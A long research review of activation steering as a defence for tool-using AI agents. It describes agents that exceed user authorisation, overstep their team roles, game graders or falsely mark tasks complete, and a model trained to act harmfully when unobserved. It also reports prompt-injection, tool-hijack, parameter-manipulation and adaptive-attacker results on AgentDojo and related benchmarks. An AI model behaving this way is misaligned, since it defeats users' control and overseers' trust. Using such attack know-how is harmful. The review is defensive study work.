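Safety components can fade or stay active with little control over the action, and both may happen in the same agent. The image tests suggest that a request loses influence as tool calls pile up after it. In the activation tests, however, safety information was still readable when the agent chose its action, but the judgment behind that information barely affected the choice. Strengthening that judgment is therefore unlikely to keep an agent safe. It would be better to steer along a direction that an engineer has fitted to actions and tested on them.

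For the email assistant, this means collecting runs in which it wrongly forwarded an invoice and closely matched runs in which it did not. The engineer can compare activations just before the tool call, fit a vector to the difference, and try applying it both while the model reads and while it writes.

The test should count forwarded invoices in complete runs and compare the steering vector with random vectors of the same length. It should include runs in which the user does want an invoice forwarded, because otherwise a vector that only suppresses tool calls would look like a success. It should also compare steering with a short written reminder, which doesn't need white-box access. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, one word in the prompt shifted the choice more than the fitted vectors did.

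## Does steering protect agents in complete tool-using tasks?

Testing whether steering protects an email assistant requires planting instructions in its mail, letting it finish the whole job and checking what it sent. Most of the experiments described so far instead scored a choice between prepared actions or counted tool calls in short runs. In September 2026, Russinovich, of Microsoft Azure, published a long series of tests of CounterSteer on complete tasks. The steered agents obeyed far fewer planted instructions and still did most of their ordinary work. However, attackers could often still change the details of a tool call that the agent was going to make anyway.

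There is much less evidence about the other safety behaviours. Few researchers have tested steering on agents that receive harmful tasks or that have a chance to exceed their authority.

### CounterSteer's five steps

For each model, the engineer first collects paired episodes. In the email case, the supplier's message would stay the same while the planted instruction varied in how much authority it claimed, whose voice it used and what it asked for. In some episodes, the user also tells the assistant to follow instructions in the mail, which arguably makes obeying correct. Without this variation, the direction did not generalise to new cases. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the dataset had 576 episodes, made from 24 versions of each of 24 samples. The software records the model's activations over the tokens of the planted instruction.

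The second step is to compute a difference-in-means direction at each layer. This direction points from resisted instructions towards obeyed ones, so the defence subtracts it.

Third, the engineer screens the candidates, and most drop out at this stage. In one check, the engineer fits the direction on separate parts of the data and compares the results, using a cosine similarity of 0.70 as the reference. In another, the engineer leaves out one level of claimed authority during fitting and measures how well the direction separates obeyed from resisted instructions at that level. Screening only ranks the candidates. The direction for GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.31 to 0.33 on the similarity check, but Russinovich kept it because it passed the later tests.

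The fourth step tests whether the candidate direction causally affects obedience. Subtracting it at a low dose must make the model obey fewer planted instructions, and adding it must make the model obey more. Adding it is more informative, because a strong push in almost any direction might reduce attacks by confusing the model, but confusion is unlikely to make it more obedient. When Russinovich added the direction for Llama-3.1-8B, attack success rose from 13.5% to 55.8%. Gemma-4-31B already obeyed every planted instruction in this test, so its rate could not rise. The test also eliminated one of the two directions that detected attacks without controlling them. Attack success was 29.9% with steering along that direction and 30.3% without.

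Finally, the engineer refits the surviving direction on all the samples and looks for layers and a dose at which the agent still works normally. In use, the software replaces each activation h with

h' = ‖h‖ × (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

α is the dose in units of σ, the standard deviation of the activations used for fitting, measured along the direction d. The rescaling keeps the activation at its original length.

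The software makes this edit at three layers, on every token of every tool result and on no other tokens. This targets the text where planted instructions arrive and leaves alone the user's own request, which the model still has to follow. Because it edits every tool result, the software doesn't need to identify which of the six emails is malicious. If a run contains no tool results, the model's output is exactly the same as without the defence.

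The edit happens during prefill and stays in the cache, so it still affects the assistant's next tool call. Russinovich also tried steering the tokens the model generates, but left this out because it didn't help enough.

### How the AgentDojo tests work

For complete tasks, Russinovich relied mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated jobs for agents. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) lists its four domains as banking (16 user tasks), Slack (21), travel (20) and workspace (40). The agent uses tools to handle emails, files and databases, and one of the tools returns text containing a planted instruction. The benchmark's code then checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task.

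AgentDojo has 629 combinations of user task and attack. Russinovich tested every model on the same 180, which cover all four domains. He ran the models with and without the attack, and with and without steering, to measure both how well steering protected them and how much it impaired their performance on the user tasks.

A defence could stop every attack by making the agent do nothing. Russinovich therefore rejects any steering setting that makes the agent fail to act more often than it does with no steering and no attack. He set no limit in advance for cases where the unsteered agent always acted, but in his held-out tests of those cases, the steered agent failed to act at most 5.8% of the time.

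An agent that runs out of tokens can also look as if it has resisted an attack. gpt-oss-20b seemed to fall for 36% of the attacks with a limit of 768 tokens per turn, but this rose to 47% of the same cases with 4,096 tokens, because it had room to finish what the attacker wanted. Russinovich reran the tests with the higher limit, and with 8,192 tokens for GLM-4.5-Air. A few runs still reached the limit, so some of the compromise rates below may be slightly too low.

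### Results for five models

The table gives the compromise rate with and without steering. The last column gives benign utility as a share of the same model's benign utility without steering.

| Model | Compromise rate, unsteered | Compromise rate, steered | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
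| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

Gemma had the largest relative improvement, from 43 compromised episodes to one. It completed 52 of 56 ordinary tasks with steering and all 56 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Llama completed only about a quarter of the ordinary tasks in the first place, so its perfect score for benign utility is weak evidence about capable agents. The utility figure for gpt-oss-20b is corrected to ignore unusual spaces and dashes that made the benchmark's text checks fail. Without that correction, it is 85.2%.

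Steering also helped gpt-oss-20b finish the user's task during an attack, raising its success rate from 62.5% to 73.9% of the normal level. Qwen improved slightly, GLM and Llama did not change, and Gemma fell from 85.0% to 79.4%.

Russinovich repeated the test on AgentDyn, a benchmark with harder and more open-ended tasks. Steering reduced the compromise rate from 39.3% to 3.1% for gpt-oss-20b and from 48.2% to 2.1% for Qwen. For GLM, the rate fell from 15.6% to 6.7%, but the model completed only 78.8% as many ordinary tasks as it did without steering. GLM had shown no such drop on AgentDojo, so an operator can't assume that a dose of steering that is harmless on one set of tasks will be harmless on another.

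It is less clear how much of the protection depends on the particular direction. In one test on gpt-oss-20b, attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time with the fitted vector and 19.1% with a matched random one. Russinovich compared only a handful of random vectors, too few for the difference to be statistically significant. On the fitting data, attack success under random vectors of the same size ranged from 0% to 47.7%. The causal test is better evidence that the direction matters, because none of the random vectors he measured made a model obey more.

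### Hijacked calls, altered arguments and delegated authority

The supplier's email could make the assistant send the invoice to a stranger when the user asked only for a summary, which Russinovich calls a tool hijack. If the user does want the assistant to send the invoice, the email might change the address. This is parameter manipulation, in which the tool call is legitimate but the attacker chooses one of its arguments. The user might also have told the assistant to do whatever the email says, which delegates authority to the supplier.

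CounterSteer stops most tool hijacks. In a test with instructions planted in web pages, it cut the hijack success rate from 98.1% to zero for both gpt-oss-20b and Qwen, across 52 attacks on each model. But in a similar test where GLM worked over several turns, steering lowered the success rate only from 94.8% to 78.1%. GLM's much better AgentDojo result therefore doesn't guarantee the same protection elsewhere.

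Parameter manipulation is harder to stop. In the web-page test, steering lowered the attack's success rate from 96.2% to 13.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 100% to 17.3% on Qwen. The rate with steering was lower on Gemma (3.8%) and GLM (1.9%). Russinovich found no workable steering strength for Llama.

The weakness is clearer when the attacker can keep trying. An automated search tested 24 wordings for each of 18 development samples against the steered gpt-oss-20b. It found a successful parameter manipulation for 13 of the 18 samples, compared with all 18 without steering, and a successful hijack for three. Steering lowered the success rate of a single attempt from 70.8% to 30.3%, which might be enough against an attacker with one chance, but an attacker can send a company dozens of emails.

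In the 144 AgentDojo cases within CounterSteer's scope, steering gpt-oss-20b reduced the number of successful attacks from 55 to zero. The other 36 cases are outside its scope because the user's request gave retrieved text the authority to instruct the assistant, so the assistant is arguably right to obey. All 14 attacks that still succeeded against the steered model were in these 36 cases.

Russinovich chose this division after seeing the failures, though he sorted the cases by the user's request alone and applied the division to every condition. The pattern is weaker for Qwen, where five of the 13 remaining compromises did not involve delegated authority. An operator will still want protection when the user does delegate authority. A user who tells an assistant to follow a supplier's payment instructions probably hasn't agreed to give the supplier the company's other files.

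### Where the model settles on an argument

Russinovich looked for the point at which gpt-oss-20b commits to an attacker's tool-call argument. He trained linear probes on the activations to predict whether the attack would succeed. Over the tokens of the planted instruction, the probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.527. They did no better at the end of the prompt or on the tokens between the planted text and the start of the output. The AUROC rose to between 0.824 and 0.903 as the model wrote the argument.

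The transcripts suggest that this happens because the planted instruction has become part of the model's own text, which CounterSteer doesn't edit, by the time the model writes the attacker's value. The model first quotes the planted sentence in its reasoning, then adopts it, and typically writes the value about 1,300 characters into its output. This fits the finding in *Says Block, Still Acts* that a written verdict affects a later action much more than an edited internal state does.

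Russinovich kept the usual edit during prefill and also steered at the point where the decision becomes readable, using the largest dose that left the agent working. On 65 held-out cases, four attacks succeeded instead of five, but that test had little room to show an improvement. The more demanding automated search still succeeded on 11 of 18 samples, compared with 13 before. When the decision becomes readable, the probes may be detecting a record of a decision the model had already made in its reasoning.

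Despite these results, the earlier activations might still contain the decision in a form that a linear probe can't detect, because a linear probe finds only information that lies along a direction. But CounterSteer also steers along a direction, so it would probably miss such information too.

The data used to fit the steering direction may be part of the problem. Russinovich built the direction using planted instructions that claim authority. Steering cut the success of such attacks by 65% to 79%, but of attacks that made no such claim by only 34%. The supplier's email could prompt the agent to change an address without sounding like an order, and CounterSteer would then be less effective.

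### Attackers who adapt to the defence

AutoDojo, an automated attacker, rewrites planted instructions over several rounds to get past the operator's defences. After six rounds, it succeeded 67.3% of the time against gpt-oss-20b without steering and 17.5% of the time with it. Steering lowered the attacker's success rate from 73.0% to 18.8% for Qwen, but only from 37.7% to 30.7% for Llama.

Against gpt-oss-20b, rewriting the texts achieved little, because the starting texts already succeeded 14.7% of the time. The protection was also uneven, and the attacker still succeeded in 45.8% of attempts in banking, where users often leave payment decisions to a document.

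Russinovich also tested steering against an attacker who knows the exact vector and dose and can compute how each change of wording affects the steered model. This attacker hijacked a tool in two of 52 cases on gpt-oss-20b. A similar attack on tool arguments did no better than the unoptimised text, but he doesn't count this as evidence of robustness because the optimisation mostly didn't work as intended.

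Another test replayed 2,052 attacks written for a public competition. Of these, 128 worked on gpt-oss-20b without steering, and none worked with it. The competitors had written the attacks for other models, which is probably why so few worked even on the unsteered agent. The test doesn't show how well competitors would do if they could practise against CounterSteer.

A defence's results on the attacks used to develop it can be misleading, as one of the failed experiments shows. In the development tests, an alternative version of CounterSteer cut the success rate of parameter manipulation from 12.6% to 6.3%. That advantage disappeared on 24 fresh cases, where the attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against the alternative and 4.2% against the original, and Russinovich rejected the alternative. With so few cases, the exact gap is uncertain.

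No live red team (a group of people who try to break a system) has attacked CounterSteer. AutoDojo stopped after six rounds, and a longer search might find more attacks. CounterSteer had no adaptive tests on Gemma or GLM. Russinovich hasn't tested wording designed to keep a planted instruction's activations away from the steering direction. If the user copies text from a malicious web page into the request, CounterSteer doesn't edit that text, because it isn't a tool result.

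All five models are far weaker than the best current agents, which already resist most planted instructions without steering. The attacks that still succeed against those agents may be the ones that steering handles worst, so we shouldn't expect the same proportional gains.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

CounterSteer also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. An agent reads these descriptions before it starts work, and an attacker who supplies a tool can hide instructions in them. *Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested steering on Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before it acts, using attacks of this kind from the MCPTox benchmark.

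The study compared three ways to steer. The first used a fixed vector calculated as a difference in means, and the second used a fixed vector built from features that a sparse autoencoder identified. The third used a separate network to produce a different edit for each input. The fixed vectors could substantially increase the model's resistance, and the network could produce even stronger defences. But the network's success depended heavily on the target outputs used to train it, and it could easily steer too strongly.

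The researchers read the transcripts and found that the difference-in-means vector often worked by making the attack less prominent to the model. The vector built from features often worked by breaking loops in which the model's reasoning reinforced itself. The gains therefore often had little to do with refusal, which is encouraging because agents should ignore the attack and still do the job.

However, the defence is harder to trust if a vector works by making one piece of text less prominent, because it might do the same to a legitimate instruction in a tool's description, such as a warning that an action can't be undone. The researchers describe their results as early and recommend checking both how a vector works and how it affects ordinary tasks. They tested only one 8-billion-parameter model, so the results don't show whether larger agents would respond in the same way.

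### Agents that do another agent's job

Steering can also make agents keep to their assigned work, at least when they build software in a team. In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied two systems in which each agent has a role, such as chief executive, programmer or code reviewer. An agent oversteps if it does another role's work. In one example, a reviewer whose instructions allowed only comments and suggestions rewrote the code.

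For each role, they ran the model on the same subtasks with and without the role's written instructions, and averaged the difference in activations to get a steering vector v. They also trained a probe on transcripts of agents that had kept to their role or overstepped it. As the agent writes each token, the probe estimates the probability p that it is overstepping, and the software changes the activation to

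h' = h + αpv

The method scales the steering vector by the probe's estimate of how likely the agent is to be overstepping, so there is no threshold at which steering switches on. With α set to 1, it applies 0.9 of the vector when the estimate is 90% and 0.05 when it is 5%.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 1,200 software tasks. In the ChatDev system, running on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the number of transcripts with overstepping fell from 987 to 132, and the share of tasks with at least one such lapse fell from 42.7% to 7.8%. In the MetaGPT system, running on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the number of transcripts with overstepping fell from 423 to 114.

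The teams also worked better. With ChatDev on Qwen, the average quality score rose from 0.755 to 0.838, and the time per task fell from 341 to 211 seconds. This makes it unlikely that the agents stayed in their roles by doing less useful work.

Steering at a constant strength prevented even more overstepping, leaving it in 93 ChatDev transcripts and 92 MetaGPT transcripts. But it sometimes produced meaningless text when the agent was already doing its own job, and the quality scores were lower. Switching the vector fully on or off at a probability of 0.5 prevented less overstepping than the graded method and scored lower on quality.

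This method steers only the tokens the agent generates, an approach that did little against parameter manipulation in CounterSteer. Timing may explain why the results differ. In one transcript, the probe's estimate began to rise before the reviewer wrote any code, so there was still time to steer the reviewer back. The warning might not always come early enough. The vector comes from the role's own instructions, so the method may work by strengthening a prompt the agent has already received.

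This does not prove that steering keeps agents within their authority. A reviewer agent that rewrites code is doing a colleague's job, which is different from opening a mailbox without permission. Yang and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to decide which transcripts contained overstepping, and nobody was trying to make the agents overstep. Both steered models are small, and in the unsteered ChatDev system smaller models overstepped more often than larger ones.

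### Few results on harmful tasks and exceeded authority

Few published results cover agents that receive harmful tasks, and they are not very encouraging. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that researchers had fine-tuned to act as agents. The steering vector came from a probe's weights. The same probe scored a harmful task lower after this fine-tuning than before, which suggests that the fine-tuning had weakened a safety signal.

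The researchers added the vector to the last token at each step of generation, multiplying its strength by 0.8 each time. After ten tokens, only about a tenth of the original strength was left, so the steering mainly affected the start of the reply. All three agents refused harmful tasks more often. But the Llama and GLM agents also refused harmless ones more often, and the effect on the Qwen agent was fairly small. The researchers conclude that this kind of steering is not practical.

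Agents can also cheat on tasks. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) subtracts a direction for this behaviour from the agent's activations as it works, all the time or only when a score passes a threshold. The evaluation counts actions such as choosing an easier grader or falsely marking a task as complete, and checks whether the agent still succeeds at the real task. This is a better measure than whether the agent says it would cheat. However, the paper uses steering to examine what the direction does, and doesn't present it as a complete defence.

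Wang and colleagues chose not to use steering in DART, their monitor for multi-turn attacks, because steering along a direction that predicts a risk may not reliably control that risk.

The lack of tests on exceeded authority is a serious gap, because the behaviour is common. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was about the same in runs where the agent finished the task (1,209 of 6,327). GLM 5.3, one of the strongest open models, exceeded its authority in 24.8% of completed runs in the worst set-up.

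Agents took unauthorised actions at similar rates whether or not those actions directly harmed anyone's safety or privacy, so a refusal vector built from harmful prompts may do little to prevent them.

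## Does a steering strength chosen in chat hold through a long agent run?

Engineers usually choose a steering strength by testing several on single chat messages and keeping one that changes the behaviour without garbling the replies. An agent's prompt, by contrast, contains tool descriptions and formatting rules for each step. The agent may also write pages of reasoning before it acts, and everything it writes goes back into its input.

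These differences could weaken the steering or strengthen it. After six emails and a long plan, a push towards caution might have little influence on the email assistant's next call. Or the push might make the assistant write one cautious sentence, which it reads at the next step and builds on, until it won't open the inbox at all. The second possibility is plausible because a written verdict strongly influenced the next action in *Says Block, Still Acts*.

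### Dose curves in chat and in an agent

*Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between chat and agent settings. The study first appeared in July, and Pinto has since heavily revised it. The revised version tests six open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, with 200 requests in each test. In chat, the model received the request after a short system prompt. In the agent version, it received the same request, word for word, inside a ReAct scaffold, a common format in which the model writes a thought, calls a tool and reads the result before thinking again. The tools were dummies that always returned the same values.

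Pinto made the refusal vectors from chat activations and applied them at five or more doses in each setting, with the largest dose at least four times the smallest. In the tests that pushed a model towards refusing, a reply counted only if it refused and was still coherent. At low doses almost nothing changes, at high doses the effect levels off, and in between it rises in an S-shaped curve. The midpoint is the dose that gives half of the full effect. A common formula for such a curve is

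share of full effect = 1 / (1 + (m / dose)^k)

where m is the midpoint and k sets the steepness. When the dose equals m, the fraction m / dose is 1 and the share is one half.

Llama-3.1-8B's midpoint rose from 4.84 in chat to 5.85 in the agent, so it needed about 21% more dose to produce the same share of refusals. Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 33.0 to 20.6, about 37% less, and Gemma-3-12B also needed about 38% less. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change. (Dose units differ between models, so only the percentages are comparable.)

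Suppose an engineer wants 80% of the full effect and tunes the steering strength in chat for the first two models. The midpoints below come from Pinto, but the steepness, k = 4, is invented for the example.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Dose chosen in chat | 6.8 | 46.7 |
| Share of full effect in chat | 80% | 80% |
| Share of full effect in the agent | 65% | 96% |
| Dose that would give 80% in the agent | 8.3 | 29.1 |

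At the strength chosen in chat, the Llama agent gets less protection than the chat tests suggested, while the Qwen agent gets 60% more steering than it needs, which does harm. At least in the first version of the study, the requests in this test were innocent, so every extra refusal was a mistake. Pinto also found that agents stopped following the scaffold's format as the steering strength rose. At the highest strength in one test of another model, OLMo-2-7B, none of the 200 chat replies was coherent.

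Skifstad and colleagues steer towards a target, which adapts the push to each activation. Someone still has to choose that target, and the best one for an agent might differ from the best one for chat.

Llama's figure is less certain than the others. Pinto warns that the data don't establish the size of its shift, and under a stricter rule about which doses to include, the confidence interval includes zero. Llama is also the only model in the study that clearly needed a higher dose as an agent than in chat. If its shift turned out to be noise, the usual danger would be over-steering, and an engineer could start by lowering the dose.

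### Why Pinto withdrew the "amplifying" and "attenuating" labels

The first version used a simpler measure, the effect of steering in the agent divided by its effect in chat. For vectors that removed refusals, this ratio was 2.00 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.43 for Yi-1.5-9B. Pinto called Gemma an amplifying model and Yi an attenuating one.

But the ratio depends on the dose. On the invented Qwen curves above, a dose of 20.6 produces 50% of the full effect in the agent and 13% in chat, a ratio of 3.8. A dose of 46.7 produces 96% and 80%, a ratio of 1.2. With the same model and vector, the first ratio suggests a large amplification and the second hardly any.

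Ratios can also fail to show that two models' required doses shifted in opposite directions. Pinto compared Llama, which needed a higher dose in the agent, with models that needed a lower one, at every dose where the ratio existed. The confidence intervals for the two ratios overlapped in 9 of 80 comparisons. The revision also removes a claim that the sign of the effect varied between models. Yi's ratio of 0.43 is below 1 but still positive, so steering had moved Yi in the intended direction.

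Pinto couldn't salvage the old labels by calculating midpoints from the old data. Of the 25 combinations of model, steering task and layer that had a range of doses in both settings, only one had enough doses for the calculation. We therefore don't know whether Gemma-2-9B and Yi-1.5-9B really need different doses as agents.

### What seems to cause the shift

Dilution does not seem to explain why the required steering strength changes between chat and agent runs. If activations were larger in agent runs, the same vector would be proportionally smaller, and every model should need a higher strength. Most of the models that shifted needed a lower one. The first version also measured how much of the vector reached later layers and found 83% to 116% of the chat level across three models, so the vector still reaches those layers, but the models respond to it differently.

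The format of the prompt seems to matter most. In the first version, Pinto steered Qwen2.5-7B away from refusal while adding the parts of an agent prompt one at a time. The thought-and-action layout accounted for nearly all of the change. Adding the tool descriptions and then real tool results made no measurable difference. Steering only before the first tool result produced 42.0 percentage points of the full 47.5-point effect, and steering only afterwards produced none. This resembles Yap's finding that a vector applied only while the model wrote its output had no detectable effect.

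If the layout is responsible, a dose tuned in one scaffold might not work in another. Engineers can't yet calculate the correction, so they have to test doses again in the scaffold the agent will use. Pinto registered a forecast of the midpoint shift before testing a new model, and the forecast failed.

The study is weak evidence for anything more exact. Its only author says that an autonomous AI system ran the experiments under his direction, and the tools in the agent runs performed no real actions. The chat prompt also included an instruction to comply, but the agent prompt did not. That might have made refusals harder to produce in chat, which would explain some of the drop in Qwen and Gemma, though not Llama's rise.

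Above all, these runs were short. The scaffold added about 150 tokens to the prompt, making it three to five times as long, so the agents started from roughly 200 tokens. He et al. reported median histories of 70,000 tokens or more in real agent sessions. Pinto didn't record how many steps each run took. At the midpoint, at least 73% of Llama's runs can be shown to have gone to five turns, but in one of the other usable tests only 4% can.

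### Steering a model that reasons first

Most current agents reason before acting, and reasoning training can change how a model responds to steering. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* (Liu and Sreedhar, ICML 2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but was trained on reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

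The behaviour was susceptibility to cognitive biases, such as ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is. On three kinds of question where both models were prone to bias, steering steadily raised the share of Llama's answers that showed the bias from 31% at one end of the dose range to 69% at the other, and the output stayed coherent. In the reasoning model, Liu and Sreedhar tried four layers, including the one where a probe detected the bias best. At layer 31, the share varied by only 5 percentage points over the whole range, with no consistent trend as the dose changed.

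A linear probe could still read the information in the reasoning model's activations, but steering with a fixed vector didn't give control, as with the judgment directions in *Says Block, Still Acts*. The reasoning model may have needed a higher steering strength, or one that changed as it reasoned. Liu and Sreedhar limit their conclusion to a fixed vector at the strengths they tried, and leave open whether adjusted strengths or edits at several layers would work. A linear boundary also separated the two kinds of answer better at some points in the reasoning than at others, which is one reason a fixed vector might fit some stretches better than others.

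A more flexible method has worked for safety behaviours. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) first scored 15 reasoning models on twenty safety principles, covering privacy, fraud, physical harm and other risks. In all 15, the reasoning was on average slightly more harmful than the final answer. Some models worked through dangerous details before refusing. In an agent, that reasoning would stay in the context for later steps, and someone might also read it in the logs.

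For each principle, Li and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector by subtracting the average activation for unsafe outputs from the average for safe ones. The software applies the vector only if the current activation is closer to the unsafe average. For example, if the privacy averages are (2, 0) for safe outputs and (0, 0) for unsafe ones, the software steers an activation of (0.5, 0) but not one of (1.6, 0). Several vectors can be active at once, and a harmless calculation should trigger few of them.

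The table shows how much this reduced the number of unsafe outputs, counting both reasoning and answers, in the three steered models. The new sources are prompt collections that were not used to make the vectors.

| Model | Held-out prompts | Prompts from new sources |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10.8% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 41.9% | 39.8% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 30.5% | 48.0% |

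So steering can affect a model's reasoning, and the gains held up on unfamiliar prompts. But more than half of the unsafe outputs remained in every case. The models were also small and answered single prompts without tools. The behaviours, the models and the number of vectors all differ from Liu and Sreedhar's, so comparing the two results can't isolate the effect of any one of these differences.

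### One dose over many turns

The effect of a vector that works on the first reply might fade or build up by the twentieth. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in 20-turn conversations. The steering pushed the model towards a subject, and a fixed series of follow-up questions required it to draw on its earlier replies. The researchers tuned every method on the first turn only, much like an engineer tuning an agent in chat.

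The paper measured the share of replies that were both on the subject and fluent. With contrastive activation addition, the method Panickssery and colleagues introduced, that share fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck repeating itself. It fell from 52% to 37% with the best of the other existing steering methods, and from 93% to 80% with the paper's own method.

Under that last method, the share of replies on the subject rose from 95% to 98%, so the combined score must have fallen because fluency did. This looks more like the effect of steering building up than wearing off. The email assistant would therefore need checks on whether its late steps still make sense, as well as whether they are still cautious.

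The key-value cache may contribute, because each new token attends to a growing number of entries that steering has altered. Diancheng Kang and colleagues (2026) blame this for the loss of coherence in long steered conversations. Pinto avoided the issue by recomputing the whole transcript at every turn, which few real services would do for a transcript of 70,000 tokens. One of Pinto's own checks stopped an experiment to measure the effect of reusing the cache, because one arm had 199 usable requests and the other had 200.

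Written instructions also become less effective over a long conversation. In the 20-turn test, the success rate of a system prompt asking for the subject fell from 91% to 71%. The best steering method started at about the same rate and finished higher. This modestly supports using steering to maintain a behaviour, because the software applies the vector to every token, while the system prompt gets further away. But the test only covered subjects of conversation, and a safety rule might behave differently.

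Training on longer conversations may help. *DIAL* (2026) presents a steering method learned from single replies. Its score dropped to 0.75 by the tenth turn of a conversation, compared with 0.16 for a model without steering. When one to four unrelated turns of only 200 to 700 tokens each preceded half of the training requests, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 over all ten turns. An engineer fitting a vector for an agent could similarly collect activations from late in real runs as well as from their first steps.

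### Models that recover from steering

A model's output becomes part of its input, so it may detect that steering has taken it off task. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one run, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered throughout with a vector for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again on probability.

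The 70-billion-parameter Llama restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered replies, and the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 replies without steering. Llama recovered in 14.8% of steered replies when the prompt told it to stop if it noticed itself going off-topic. Many agents have similar instructions to check their work, which might make them harder to steer.

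McKenzie and colleagues then tested whether the model was detecting the steering or only reacting to off-topic text. They gave the off-topic openings to Llama with steering switched off. Llama restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching steered runs. About 95% of the unsteered restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. So the text alone can trigger a restart, and steering makes recovery harder.

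It is less clear why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. The researchers scored the relevance of what the steered model wrote from three starting points. Its text averaged 8.7 with nothing before it, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text therefore explains about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction might explain the rest, or the correction might trigger an internal process that opposes the vector. Switching off 26 features linked to self-correction cut the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%.

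The count includes only recoveries that a model announces. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that had to continue from a false statement. Without steering, it would write something like "Just kidding!" and give the right facts. Steering removed the phrase, but the model still switched to the right facts. A search for restarts may therefore miss some recoveries in smaller models.

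Nobody has yet shown that models resist safety steering in this way, and McKenzie and colleagues leave the question open. A refusal is a sensible reply to a harmful request, so a model should be less likely to correct it as a mistake. The risk is greater when steering makes an agent cautious about an ordinary task. If the agent stops to ask about an email the user has clearly told it to send, it might then treat the question as a mistake and send the email. The same tendency could also protect an agent against someone who steers it for harmful ends, because the model cannot distinguish harmful steering from safety steering.

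### Differences between one input and the next

A dose curve describes an average over many requests. Pinto's models always chose the most probable token, so each request produced the same reply every time. At the midpoint, the vector had therefore changed the outcome for about half of the requests it could change. A dose that suits the average will be too weak for some requests and stronger than necessary for others.

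In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues applied steering vectors at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how quickly a model's preference between two multiple-choice answers changed with strength. The effect varied widely between questions, and on some the vector shifted the preference in the wrong direction. Averages across questions were more consistent. Behaviours that steered well under one kind of prompt usually steered well under another, with a correlation of 0.89 for a Llama 2 model and 0.69 for a Qwen model.

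Pinto reviews several attempts from 2026 to predict where steering will work. Joschka Braun found two useful signs in the data used to build a vector: whether the individual difference vectors point in similar directions, and whether the steering vector separates the two sets of examples cleanly. Chenrui Fan and colleagues use activations early in the reply to predict which combinations of prompt, concept and strength will succeed. Lang Gao and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the similarity of the difference vectors and how a particular input would respond. Fan's approach looks the most useful for agents, because the software could check the first few tokens and then raise the steering strength or call a monitor. Each study covered a single setting, so none shows whether the same signs hold in a tool-using scaffold.

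The examples used to make a steering vector also affect how well it works. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* tested 24 vectors on Gemma-2-2B-it, each fitted to one example to stop the model refusing harmful requests. The best vector succeeded on 96.9% of the test requests, but only three of the 24 passed 70%.

A similar experiment used steering to make a model safer. Other researchers had trained the model to choose the harmful of two actions whenever a scenario implied that nobody was watching. Subtracting a vector fitted to a single scenario in which the model behaved well changed 83.4% of its harmful choices to harmless ones, and disturbed only 1.1% of the choices that were already harmless. However, this was the best of several vectors. The researchers suggest trying each vector on a few spare examples before relying on it. For an agent,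 those examples should include steps from late in a run.

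## Can steering weaken safety or usefulness?

Trying a vector on a few spare examples shows whether it produces the behaviour an engineer wants, but not what else it changes. Suppose a company adds a friendliness vector to make its email assistant sound warmer. The replies improve, but nobody checks whether the assistant still refuses to write a message that impersonates a bank. In chat tests, vectors unrelated to safety made models comply with harmful requests. Vectors meant to make an agent safer can also make it worse at its ordinary work.

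### How an edit for one behaviour changes another

Directions for different behaviours are rarely at exact right angles, so a push along one usually moves the activation a little along others. Take activations with two entries, let the refusal direction be r = (1, 0), and suppose the model refuses whenever the first entry is above 2. A harmful request produces (3, 1), so the model refuses it. Let the friendliness vector be (−0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and a cosine of −0.6 with r. At a dose of 2,

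(3, 1) + 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.6)

The second entry has risen, as the engineer wanted. But the first has fallen below 2, and the model now complies. For vectors of length 1, the side effect is

change along the refusal direction = dose × cosine

A positive cosine causes the opposite problem. If the vector were (0.6, 0.8), steering would move a harmless request from (1, 1) to (2.2, 2.6), and the model would refuse it. The engineer can remove the overlap by setting the vector's first entry to zero, but this works only if refusal depends on that direction alone.

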